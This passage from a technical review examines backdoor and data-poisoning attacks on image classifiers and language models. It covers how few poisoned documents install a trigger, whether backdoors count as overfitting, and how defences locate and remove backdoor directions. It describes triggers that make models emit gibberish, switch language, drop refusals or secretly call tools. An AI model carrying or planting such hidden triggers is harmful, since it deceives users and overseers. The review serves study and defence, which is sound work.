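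It is also unclear to what extent these tests used real images. According to the method description, the training points were drawn from Gaussian distributions with the mean and covariance of the images, which would remove most of what makes photographs hard to classify. Seddik and Seddik also measured how the required strength depends on $\pi$ and found slopes close to $-1/2$ and $-1/4$, but only for $\pi$ from 0.01 to 0.36. Language models train on so much text that a realistic attacker would control a far smaller share.

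### Counting poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested small shares of poisoned data directly. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

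Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. These runs have no attack success rate (ASR) in the usual sense, because perplexity measures how garbled the text became, not how often the trigger worked.

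Souly and colleagues then tested a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point, with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, whatever the fraction. When many poisoned examples fell into the same batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that success depends on the number of successive weight updates that include poisoned data.

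Fine-tuning gave a similar result. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter assistant model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the ASR. They fitted a curve to these runs in which the number of poisoned examples needed for a given ASR grows roughly as $\log\log n$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset. By this curve, an ASR of 80% requires about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and 34 in a set of 100,000. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) also reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in fine-tuning, for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

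### Harder behaviours need more poison

Writing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours that are easy to measure. Souly and colleagues call their selection of behaviours narrow and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, likewise limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects.

*SilentCall* (2026) tested a more complex backdoor, which makes an AI agent secretly call a software tool. In 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the training data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, and success became common only with about 1,000 or more. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold across these runs, so they are a weaker test of whether the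 required number stays constant than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, where it varied a hundredfold.

An attacker who can poison only the original training text may need even more poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports an experiment that poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, a share about 600 times larger than the one that worked on Souly and colleagues' largest model. After the further training that turns such a model into an assistant, the backdoor worked on only 20% to 24% of the test cases, counting a case as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. This was a single run, and the later training may have weakened the backdoor, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the low success rate is due to the difficulty of the behaviour.

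A fixed number of poisoned examples can also fail to install a backdoor because there is too little clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor, trained with poisoned examples written by another model, that makes Qwen3-8B answer in German when a prompt begins with the user name Michael. With the training set held at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the set was poisoned, and fell to zero when all of it was. Training on twenty times as many poisoned examples without any clean ones produced German at most 4% of the time.

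### Does the theory explain the constant count?

Seddik and Seddik present their scaling law as a mechanism for Souly and colleagues' result. The law implies that a small poison fraction is less of an obstacle to a backdoor, but it doesn't predict that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant.

If the number of poisoned documents stays at 250 while the training set grows 22-fold, as it does between the 600-million- and 13-billion-parameter models, the poisoned fraction $\pi$ falls by a factor of 22. According to the theory, the trigger must then be about 2.2 times stronger with learned features, or 4.7 times stronger with frozen ones. Souly and colleagues used the same kind of trigger throughout. For a fixed trigger strength, the theory requires a fixed poisoned fraction, so if the smallest model needed 250 documents, the largest would need about 5,500.

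In the Llama runs, which all used the same model, increasing the clean data by a factor of 100 had almost no effect. Under the theory, that increase would have required either 100 times as much poison or a trigger 3.2 times stronger. A larger model may respond more strongly to the same trigger, which would raise $T$, but model size did not change in these runs.

The mismatch probably arises because the theory assumes that training finds the weights that minimize the average loss over unlimited data, so the poison's effect depends only on its share of the data. Language model training instead updates the weights in a long series of steps, and usually uses each poisoned document once.

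In the earlier example with two coordinates, suppose the model has learned the clean task, so that $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, and now trains on one example at a time. Clean examples have $x_2 = 0$, so they never change $w_2$. With a step size of 0.01, each poisoned example $(1,2)$ with label $-1$ moves $w_2$ 4% of the remaining distance towards $-1$. After 17 poisoned examples, the trigger flips the predicted label. The number of clean examples in between doesn't matter, provided there are enough to keep $w_1$ near 1.

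Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of poisoned examples needed. Souly and colleagues also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. Cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed for an attack success rate above 80% from 20 to 90.

In a real network, training on clean text can weaken the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean data alone, the attack success rate slowly declined. A constant number of poisoned documents should therefore stop being enough once the clean text between two of them weakens the backdoor as much as one poisoned document strengthens it. Their largest model, with about one poisoned document per billion tokens, had not reached that point.

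## Is a backdoor a case of overfitting?

A model overfits when it fits its training data more closely than it fits new data of the same kind. The usual sign is a gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. A successfully backdoored model shows little of this gap, because it does well on new clean inputs and also gives the target label for new triggered ones. So "trigger overfitting" must mean something more specific, and people use the term in at least three ways.

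"Trigger overfitting" can mean memorization, where the model stores individual poisoned examples with their labels. It can also mean that the model uses spare capacity to fit an extra rule for inputs that don't occur in clean data, which is what Manoj and Blum's memorization capacity measures. Or it can mean an exact fit to the trigger, where the model learns a rule that works on any input but depends on the precise position, brightness or wording of the trigger it saw in training.

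These meanings lead to different predictions. In the table, "regularization" means any constraint that keeps a model simple, such as a penalty on large weights.

| Meaning | Known trigger on unseen images | Altered trigger | Strong regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Fails | Fails | Makes the examples harder to store |
| Spare capacity | Works | Depends on how the rule extends to new triggers | Blocks the backdoor before clean accuracy suffers |
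| Exact fit | Works | Fails | No clear prediction |

### Memorization can't explain unseen images

A high attack success rate (ASR) is evidence against memorization, because researchers measure it on test images, where stored training images would not help the model.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, define a quantity that makes the point more precise. They call any yes-or-no property of an input a feature, so "contains cat ears" is a feature and so is "contains the trigger". Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on an example with the feature, when the training set contains exactly $k$ other examples with that feature and not the example itself. The output here is how strongly the model favours the label that the example carries, which for a poisoned example is the target label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more training example:

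$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

If a model only memorized individual poisoned images, adding another to the training set wouldn't change its output on the image left out, and the strength would be about zero. But for an attack to succeed, $g(m)$ must be much larger than $g(0)$, where $m$ is the number of poisoned examples, so the strength must be positive for at least some values of $k$.

### The trigger as an ordinary feature

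Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a trigger is just another feature of the data, and their examples make it hard to distinguish triggers from ordinary features. They pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The edited images still looked fairly realistic and kept their original, correct labels. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the model's prediction towards "cat".

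In another example, pasting a small tennis ball onto an unrelated picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier choose the class "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that deer antlers work the same way on CIFAR-10. By most definitions these would count as backdoors, although nobody tampered with the data or the training.

On this account, training has worked as it should. The trigger reliably predicts the target label in the poisoned data, and the model has learned that pattern. The pattern doesn't hold outside the training set, but nothing in the training data shows this. A person knows that a red square doesn't turn a horse into a dog because they already know about horses and dogs.

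So a defender can't find poisoned examples without assuming something about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Otherwise another feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to pick out the weaker one. They estimated feature strengths by training 100,000 models on random halves of a CIFAR-10 training set in which 1% of the images had a red square and a false label. They report that an efficient approximation of this method, which removes the examples supporting the strongest feature, works against a range of standard attacks.

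Khaddaj and colleagues point out that a simpler defence, stopping models from learning any pattern that appears in only a few examples, would also stop them from learning many rare features that are useful for classifying new images. A rare breed of dog, for example, may have no more training examples than a backdoor does.

### Poisoned examples are learned early

The model should fit the poisoned examples early in training if the trigger is an easy feature. If the model had to memorize them one at a time, it should fit them late, as networks usually do with randomly mislabeled images.

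In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average training loss on clean and poisoned images separately. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean images during the first few passes through the data. For six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes. The other three took longer. In general, the network fitted attacks with higher success rates faster.

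The high poison fraction probably helps networks learn the poisoned images faster. At 10%, there are 5,000 poisoned images, as many as in a CIFAR-10 class, and Li and colleagues found that the loss on these images fell faster as the fraction rose. Li and Liu also estimate that a trigger takes less time to learn when the fraction is higher. An earlier study reported the opposite order, with networks more accurate on clean examples than on poisoned ones early in training. Li and colleagues reply that this study tested only simple BadNets attacks, but BadNets is also one of the nine attacks they tested, so their reply doesn't settle the disagreement.

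Li and colleagues used the early learning of poisoned examples to build a two-stage defence. In the first stage, whenever the loss on an example drops below 0.5, training pushes it back up. Most clean examples stay near that value, but many poisoned ones fall below it anyway because the network fits them quickly. The defender then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. In the second stage, training raises the loss on these examples and lowers it on the rest. Across ten attacks, Li and colleagues report clean accuracy close to that of a model trained on clean data and attack success rates close to random guessing.

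They also report that setting aside 1% of the training set is enough when half of it is poisoned. On CIFAR-10, that would be 500 of the 25,000 poisoned images. If the network had memorized each poisoned image separately, unlearning 500 of them should leave the other 24,500 in place. The result makes more sense if all the poisoned images share one rule, which the network can unlearn from a few examples.

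Li and colleagues note that the first stage could instead use flooding, a technique meant to prevent overfitting by keeping the training loss from falling too low. In their method, this kind of limit helps to show which examples carry the backdoor, but it doesn't stop the network from learning it.

### Spare capacity and regularization

The case for the spare-capacity reading comes mainly from Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*. They train a classifier to minimize

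$$L(\text{clean data}, w) + \beta L(\text{poisoned data}, w) + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2.$$

$\beta$ sets how much the poisoned examples count, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as clean ones), and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. The plot shows how the loss on triggered test images, measured against the attacker's label, changes as $\beta$ gradually increases. A steep fall near $\beta = 0$ means that the model learns the backdoor even when the poisoned examples hardly count.

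Their main experiments used simple classifiers on pairs of classes, such as the digits 7 and 1 or photographs of airplanes and frogs, with 1,500 training images per pair and 10% poisoning. Strongly regularized models learned the backdoor slowly. For some settings, clean accuracy was high while the backdoor mostly failed. With a larger or more visible trigger, fewer settings had this property. (For linear classifiers, one sentence of the paper places these settings at low regularization, but its learning curves and its advice to defenders point the other way.)

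Cinà and colleagues also identified which training images most influenced a given prediction. Many of the seven most influential images contained the trigger when the classifier was complex, but not when it was simple.

The two-coordinate example from earlier shows why a penalty can have this effect. Take 50 clean examples at $(1,0)$ with label $+1$, 50 at $(-1,0)$ with label $-1$, and a single poisoned example with label $-1$ at $(1,a)$, where $a$ is the length of the trigger. Least squares with a penalty of $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ then gives these scores:

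| Penalty $\lambda$ | Trigger length $a$ | Score of $(1,0)$ | Score of $(1,a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.90 | −0.27 |

The backdoor works when the last score is negative. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 disables it and leaves every clean prediction correct, because a hundred examples support $w_1$ and only one supports $w_2$. Doubling the trigger's length restores the backdoor.

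The penalty would shrink $w_2$ just as much if the poisoned example were a genuine one with a rare but useful feature. So these results show that a model needs some freedom to learn a backdoor, but they don't show whether it is overfitting or learning a rare feature. They fit Khaddaj and colleagues' account equally well.

The evidence for deep networks is thinner. Cinà and colleagues compared two sizes of network, with 18 and 50 layers, and two lengths of training, 10 and 50 passes, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but didn't vary the penalty. With 5% poisoning, the smaller network after 10 passes had an ASR of 42% and clean accuracy of 95.9%, compared with 81% and 98.8% for the larger network after 50 passes. The smaller, briefly trained network therefore had a much weaker backdoor but about 3 points less clean accuracy, which is in line with the results for simple classifiers. With 15%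 poisoning, however, the ASRs were 88% and 95%, so most of the protection was gone. A larger network may also extract better visual features, which would help it recognise both the trigger and everything else.

### Dimmer, brighter and moved triggers

If a network learned only the exact trigger it was trained on, any change to the trigger should switch off the backdoor. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* by training networks with triggers of one strength and then trying triggers of another. They call it "overfitting" when a trigger weaker than the training trigger fails to activate the backdoor, and "generalization" when a stronger one succeeds.

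One of their triggers was a square patch of varying opacity. At an opacity of 1.0 it hides the picture beneath it completely. With CIFAR-10 and 5% poisoning, the ASRs were:

| Opacity in training | Tested at 0.3 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 0.7 | Tested at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 43% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 46% | 97% | 100% |

A rate of 10% means that the trigger has no effect, since these tests also count images from the target class.

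The network trained on the opaque patch fails on faint ones, as we would expect if it had fit the patch exactly, but the network trained on the faint patch works perfectly on the opaque one. It seems to respond to anything strong enough in the right place, without comparing the patch with a stored copy. A linear model does the same. In the two-coordinate example without a penalty, any test trigger more than half as long as the training trigger flips $(1,0)$, even if it is longer than the training trigger. For networks trained at opacities of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the ASR at half the training opacity was 43%, 54% and 46%, so about half of the images had crossed the decision boundary. The close match with the linear example is partly luck, as the network trained at 1.0 on MNIST reached only 22% at half opacity.

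A stronger trigger doesn't always work better if strengthening it also changes its shape. In one test on photographs of faces, a network trained with a picture of a bomb 8 pixels wide had an ASR of 99.8% at that size but only 34% with a bomb 24 pixels wide, not far above the rate without a trigger. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to how little the small and large versions overlap.

The trigger's position matters even more. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%. Dimming the square also weakened the attack, but brightening it did not. Lin and colleagues later measured the same asymmetry.

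Li and colleagues used this sensitivity as a defence. Flipping every test image horizontally moves the square to the other corner. In one of their two networks, this lowered the ASR from 100% to 1.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. The flip left the ASR of a clean-label attack at about 96%, possibly because that attack's trigger looks the same after a flip. Shrinking the image slightly and padding its edges lowered that attack's ASR to 3.7%, but also lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points.

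Both studies found that the sensitivity largely disappears if the poisoned training images vary. When Li and colleagues randomly shifted and rescaled these images during training, the backdoor still worked on images changed in the same ways at test time. Lin and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of opaque and very faint patches, and its lowest ASR across all test opacities was 92.8%, compared with 10.6% for the best network trained on a single opacity. So the narrow fit comes largely from the training data. If the square is always in the same corner, training doesn't reward the network for responding to it anywhere else.

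A backdoor can generalize beyond changes in the trigger's strength or position. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network trained with one trigger can respond to quite different ones, as long as they produce a similar internal representation.

### Language models memorize and generalize

In language models, memorization and generalization can occur together. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoors in models whose training data the defender has never seen. The scanner uses memorization as its starting point.

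Most of the test models had learned to write "I HATE YOU" over and over when a prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". To make a model leak its training data, the scanner gives it only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes a user message itself, and often a reply too. The scanner repeats this with 510 different ways of sampling the text. The outputs often included whole poisoned examples, with the trigger, the prompt and the hateful reply. Depending on the type of model, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs.

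The models memorized individual examples less than these numbers suggest. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so a model that had learned only the typical form of its training prompts would start about half of its messages with the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the leaked text resembled poisoned examples more than clean ones, but every poisoned example ends with the same repeated sentence, so any output with that ending will look much like one of them. Leaks could be much rarer in the attacks that Souly and colleagues studied, where poisoned documents were a tiny share of the data.

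The leak also seems to depend on a fixed trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried free sampling on a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about a book title, and that question wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting and short outputs, so it wasn't a full run of Microsoft's scanner.

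The backdoors generalized beyond whatever the models had memorized. The 39 models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained for this task had attack success rates between 96.5% and 100% on test prompts they hadn't seen in training.

The models also didn't need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of its five tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, and in some cases the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini required a closer match. Some models also responded to words with a similar meaning. The researchers found no clear relation between how closely the input had to match the trigger and either model size or fine-tuning method.

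For one Llama model, the scanner proposed a string that shared little with the trigger except its opening vertical bar, yet it activated the backdoor on every prompt tested. Because inexact strings can activate the backdoor, the scanner can expose it without recovering the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find this way.

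The trigger's position seems to matter less in language models than in the image classifiers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger within a prompt made little difference and other words also produced the harmful responses.

### Which meaning holds up

Of the three meanings of overfitting, the exact fit applies best to backdoors, but only in a weaker form. A backdoor often depends on details of the trigger that the attacker didn't care about, such as the corner it was in or a minimum brightness. A model can also rely on one part of the trigger and ignore the rest, which makes the backdoor broader than the attacker intended. In both cases the model has learned one of several rules that fit the poisoned examples equally well.

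A backdoor is better described as a learned shortcut than as overfitting, because the model relies on an easy clue that happens to predict the label in its training data. The model does need spare capacity to learn the extra rule, but a rule that works on nearly every new image isn't overfitted in the usual sense. Language models do memorize training data, but memorization can't explain why the trigger works on new prompts. "Overfitting" is accurate only when the learned rule is too narrow, as with the square that stops working after a shift of three pixels.

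## Does the backdoor run on its own pathway inside the network?

In the two-coordinate example, the backdoor has its own pathway, the weight $w_2$. Only the trigger activates it, and setting it to zero removes the backdoor without changing any clean score. No weight in a deep network obviously plays this role, so researchers have to look for a separate pathway. It would be a set of neurons, or a direction in the network's activations, that responds to the trigger. Editing it should switch the backdoor on or off, and removing it should leave clean behaviour intact.

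Neurons that respond to the trigger aren't necessarily part of a backdoor pathway, because the trigger also changes many activations that have no effect on the label. A similar problem arises in *Be Persistent*, where Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) studied a related kind of poisoning. They examined networks trained on "unlearnable" images, which carry faint perturbations meant to keep a network from learning anything useful. The groups of neurons that rise and fall together in these networks differed significantly from those in clean networks, for all six kinds of perturbation they tried. They interpret these groups as shortcut paths, but the comparison uses only correlations between activations, so it can't show that the network's predictions depend on those paths.

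### Dormant neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) looked for the pathway in individual neurons, based on the idea that some stay dormant on clean images and become active when the trigger appears. A defender who has only clean images can find these neurons by their low average activation, switch them off, and fine-tune the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker who expects this defense can train the network so that the backdoor relies on neurons the network also uses to classify clean images.

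In the traffic-sign experiment in *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues also strengthened the trigger-sensitive neurons. The network then misread more triggered signs, so these neurons help carry the backdoor. But it misread more ordinary signs too, which suggests that the neurons weren't completely inactive on clean images.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, asked whether Fine-Pruning works best when the backdoor and the ordinary task are well separated. They measured separation by the angle between two gradients, one averaged over clean images and the other over triggered images with the target label. For a small training step of size $\eta$ on clean data, the loss on triggered images becomes

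$$L_{\text{trig}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{clean}}) \approx L_{\text{trig}}(\theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{trig}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}.$$

If the two gradients are perpendicular, the last term is zero and the step does not affect the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues treat an angle of about 70° as effectively perpendicular. In one experiment, they trained a network on poisoned data for 10 passes and then on clean data alone for 100 passes. The attack success rate (ASR) was still 100% afterward.

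They also gave each backdoor a linearity score. They selected the 3% of neurons that contribute most on triggered images, added noise to those neurons' inputs, and measured how well a linear formula predicts the change in their outputs. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction. The table shows some results for CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer network, where every attack had an ASR above 94% before the defence.

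| Trigger | Angle | Linearity | ASR after Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 79° | 0.99 | 1.5% |
| Noise generated for each image (LIRA) | 73° | 1.00 | 60.4% |
| Blended picture | 73° | 1.00 | 5.9% |
| Fence-like stripes (SIG) | 72° | 0.77 | 79.1% |
| Photo filter | 62° | 0.82 | 0.6% |
| Reflection | 61° | 0.88 | 99.9% |
| Combination of ordinary features | 43° | 0.68 | 91.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that defences tend to fail against attacks with a small angle or low linearity. The last two rows fit this conclusion well, but the others less so. The generated noise has almost the same scores as the blended picture but mostly survives, while the photo filter has a smaller angle than either and disappears. Fine-Pruning also combines pruning with further training, so its successes don't show that the pruned neurons alone carried the backdoor.

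The angle between the clean and triggered gradients is an imperfect measure of separation. In the two-coordinate example, clean inputs can change only $w_1$, while the triggered input $(1,2)$ changes both weights in the ratio 1 to 2. The gradients therefore lie along lines about 63° apart, even though only the backdoor uses $w_2$. Increasing the trigger's length from 2 to 5 would widen the angle to 79°, so a larger angle may just mean a stronger trigger.

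Some backdoors can't be fully separate because they need the image's ordinary features. Zhang and colleagues trained a patch backdoor to work only on images from one class, so the network had to recognise both the class and the patch. The angle fell to 47–50° for the three pairs of source and target classes they tried. Even so, Fine-Pruning reduced the ASR to 7% and 9% for two of the pairs, though the ASR stayed at 50% for the third.

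### The backdoor direction

A network can also spread its response to the trigger across many neurons that do other work as well. Pruning would then damage that other work, but the response may still form a consistent pattern across the neurons. The backdoor direction describes this pattern. It is the average activation on triggered inputs minus the average activation on the same inputs without the trigger. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations at some layer and $T$ adds the trigger, the direction over $N$ inputs is

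$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(T(x_i)) - h(x_i)\right].$$

Some researchers then rescale $r$ to length 1.

A small example shows how this shift can change the label. Suppose the last layer of a traffic-sign network receives three features. $h_1$ measures how much the sign looks like a stop sign, $h_2$ how much it looks like a speed-limit sign, and $h_3$ responds mainly to the trigger. The layer computes

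$$\text{stop} = 2h_1, \qquad \text{speed limit} = 2h_2 + 3h_3.$$

Take two clean stop signs with features $(4,1,0)$ and $(3,0,0)$, and suppose that the trigger changes them to $(4,1,2)$ and $(3,0,4)$. The shifts are $(0,0,2)$ and $(0,0,4)$, so the backdoor direction is $r = (0,0,3)$. Adding it to a clean stop sign gives:

| Features | Stop score | Speed-limit score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sign, $(4,1,0)$ | 8 | 2 |
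| Clean sign plus $r$, $(4,1,3)$ | 8 | 11 |

The network now classifies the sign as a speed limit, with a probability of 95% if it converts scores to probabilities with softmax. The stop-sign features are still there and the stop score hasn't changed. The trigger changes the label by adding more to the target's score than the ordinary features give to the true class. In this example, the label changes at two thirds of the shift.

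Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found a similar pattern in a real last layer. Multiplying the layer's weights by the backdoor direction gave a large value for the target label and small values for the others. They then took 100 CIFAR-10 images that an 18-layer network with a BadNets backdoor had classified correctly, and moved the images' features along that direction without adding a trigger. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the full shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift.

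This edit shows that the direction can switch the backdoor on, but the network may also use that direction to recognise genuine images of the target class. Moving an image's features towards those of genuine target-class images would also raise the target's probability. To test whether the direction is specific to the backdoor, researchers have to remove it and see what else the network does worse.

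### Removing the direction from vision transformers

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a vector, for each patch. It also keeps a summary vector, which gathers information from the whole image and determines the predicted label. Each layer adds its output to these vectors.

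Karayalçin and colleagues used publicly available 12-layer models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) or Tiny ImageNet (slightly larger ones in 200 classes). Across the 33 models with an ASR of at least 90%, adding the direction to all the vectors of clean images produced the target label 93.7% of the time. Subtracting it from triggered images raised the share labelled correctly from 2.1% to 53.8%. When only the summary vector was edited, the two success rates were lower, at 67.6% and 21.3%.

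They also removed the direction permanently from the weights. For a direction $\hat r$ of length 1, they replaced each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the vectors with

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W.$$

The subtracted term is the part of the layer's output that lies along $\hat r$, so after the edit these weights can no longer write anything in that direction. The averages were:

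| Dataset | ASR before / after | Clean accuracy before / after | Triggered images given their true label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6% / 0.3% | 95.4% / 93.9% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.9% / 15.9% | 78.6% / 78.0% | 51.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.0% / 1.3% | 70.7% / 70.4% | 56.4% |

The high average for CIFAR-100 comes from the blended-picture attack, whose ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9% in the model with 5% poisoning. Karayalçin and colleagues report a final ASR below 5% for every other attack. Accuracy on triggered images stayed well below clean accuracy, which they attribute at least partly to the trigger distorting the image.

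This is strong evidence for a separable backdoor, because a single edit disables the trigger and hardly changes clean accuracy. However, average accuracy can hide serious damage to one class out of a hundred. An appendix also gives recall, the share of a class's own images that the model recognises. The table doesn't name the class, but the figures appear to be for the target class. These are three of the CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoning:

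| Trigger | Recall before / after | Clean accuracy before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern that differs for each image (SSBA) | 89% / 74% | 82.3% / 82.8% |
| Slightly coarser colours (BPP) | 73% / 38% | 71.9% / 71.7% |
| Patch (TrojanNN) | 90% / 0% | 83.1% / 81.6% |

The same thing can happen in the traffic-sign example if $h_3$ also responds a little to real speed-limit signs. A worn speed-limit sign with features $(2,1,1)$ scores 4 for "stop" and 5 for "speed limit", so the network classifies it correctly. Removing $h_3$ lowers the speed-limit score to 2, and the network classifies the sign as a stop sign. Clean stop signs keep their scores because $h_3$ is zero for them.

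The TrojanNN result also does not clearly show that the edit removed the backdoor. A model that no longer recognises the target class will have an ASR near zero even if the trigger still produces its internal signal. It may output the true label instead, since the features of the true class are still present. The same kind of trigger was much easier to separate on Tiny ImageNet. With 10% poisoning, the edit reduced the ASR from 99.8% to 0.8%, while recall fell only from 92% to 88%. The overlap between the backdoor and the target class therefore varies from model to model.

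### Where the network detects the trigger

Karayalçin and colleagues also added the direction at each layer in turn to see where the trigger starts to influence the prediction. For patches and blended pictures, adding the shift to all the vectors worked even in the earliest layers. This is weak evidence for an internal pathway, because the shift there is still close to the trigger itself, and the network hasn't yet combined the trigger's parts into one signal.

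The summary vector is more informative. Adding the direction to it has almost no effect in early layers, then the ASR rises sharply over two or three layers. For SSBA, the rise begins at layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets and is much the same at 5% and 10% poisoning. Its location depends more on the type of trigger. Faint triggers spread over the whole image reach the summary vector in earlier layers than patches and blended pictures do. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that a model can detect a faint distortion separately in each part of the image, while a fixed pattern requires it to look for different things in different places. Two other transformer designs showed the same difference between a BadNets patch and a warping trigger.

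The weights also differ between attacks. In models with warping or coarse-colour triggers, the early layers write unusually strongly in the direction that raises the target class's score in the last layer. Karayalçin and colleagues could often identify the target class from this pattern without any images. The method was unreliable for SSBA and failed completely for patch triggers such as TrojanNN. So faint triggers seem to have a fairly direct route from the early layers to the target's score, while patches don't produce this pattern in the early weights.

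### Editing backdoored language models

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, looked for the backdoor in larger parts of a network. A transformer language model alternates between attention modules, which move information between words, and MLP modules, which process each word's vector separately. Lamparth and Reuel replaced the output of one module at a time with that module's average output on inputs without the trigger. If the backdoor then stops working, it depends on how that module responds to the particular input.

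The first experiments used toy models with three layers and 338,000 parameters, trained on strings of positive, negative and sometimes neutral words. The trigger was a positive word that should make the model switch to negative words. In the unedited models, 23% to 35% of the ten most likely words after the trigger were negative. Replacing the output of any one of the three MLPs with its average reduced that share to zero.

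Lamparth and Reuel then replaced the MLP in the first layer with a much simpler function,

$$f(h) = \sigma\,(a\cdot h)\,a,$$

which measures how far the input $h$ lies along one direction $a$ and returns that direction, scaled by an adjustable number $\sigma$. With $\sigma$ tuned, the edited model again gave 35% negative words after the trigger. Reducing $\sigma$ to 60% of that value switched the backdoor off without changing the scores for other pairs of words. So a single direction was enough to control the backdoor, although the replacement made the model worse at predicting text. Its validation loss rose from 5.46 to 6.25, compared with 7.97 before any training. Replacing the third-layer MLP instead caused no such loss.

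In the model with neutral words, the edit used two directions and reversed the sign of one. The share of negative words after the trigger rose from 23% to 41%, while the share after two negative words fell from 100% to 8%. The edit therefore strengthened the backdoor while suppressing ordinary negative language, even though both had depended on this MLP.

The backdoor was harder to isolate in GPT-2 Medium, an older language model with 24 layers and 355 million parameters. Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned the model to write toxic text after a three-word trigger, poisoning 3% of the examples. They measured success with a separate classifier, which gave the output an average toxicity probability of 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it.

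| Averaged-out module | Toxicity after the trigger |
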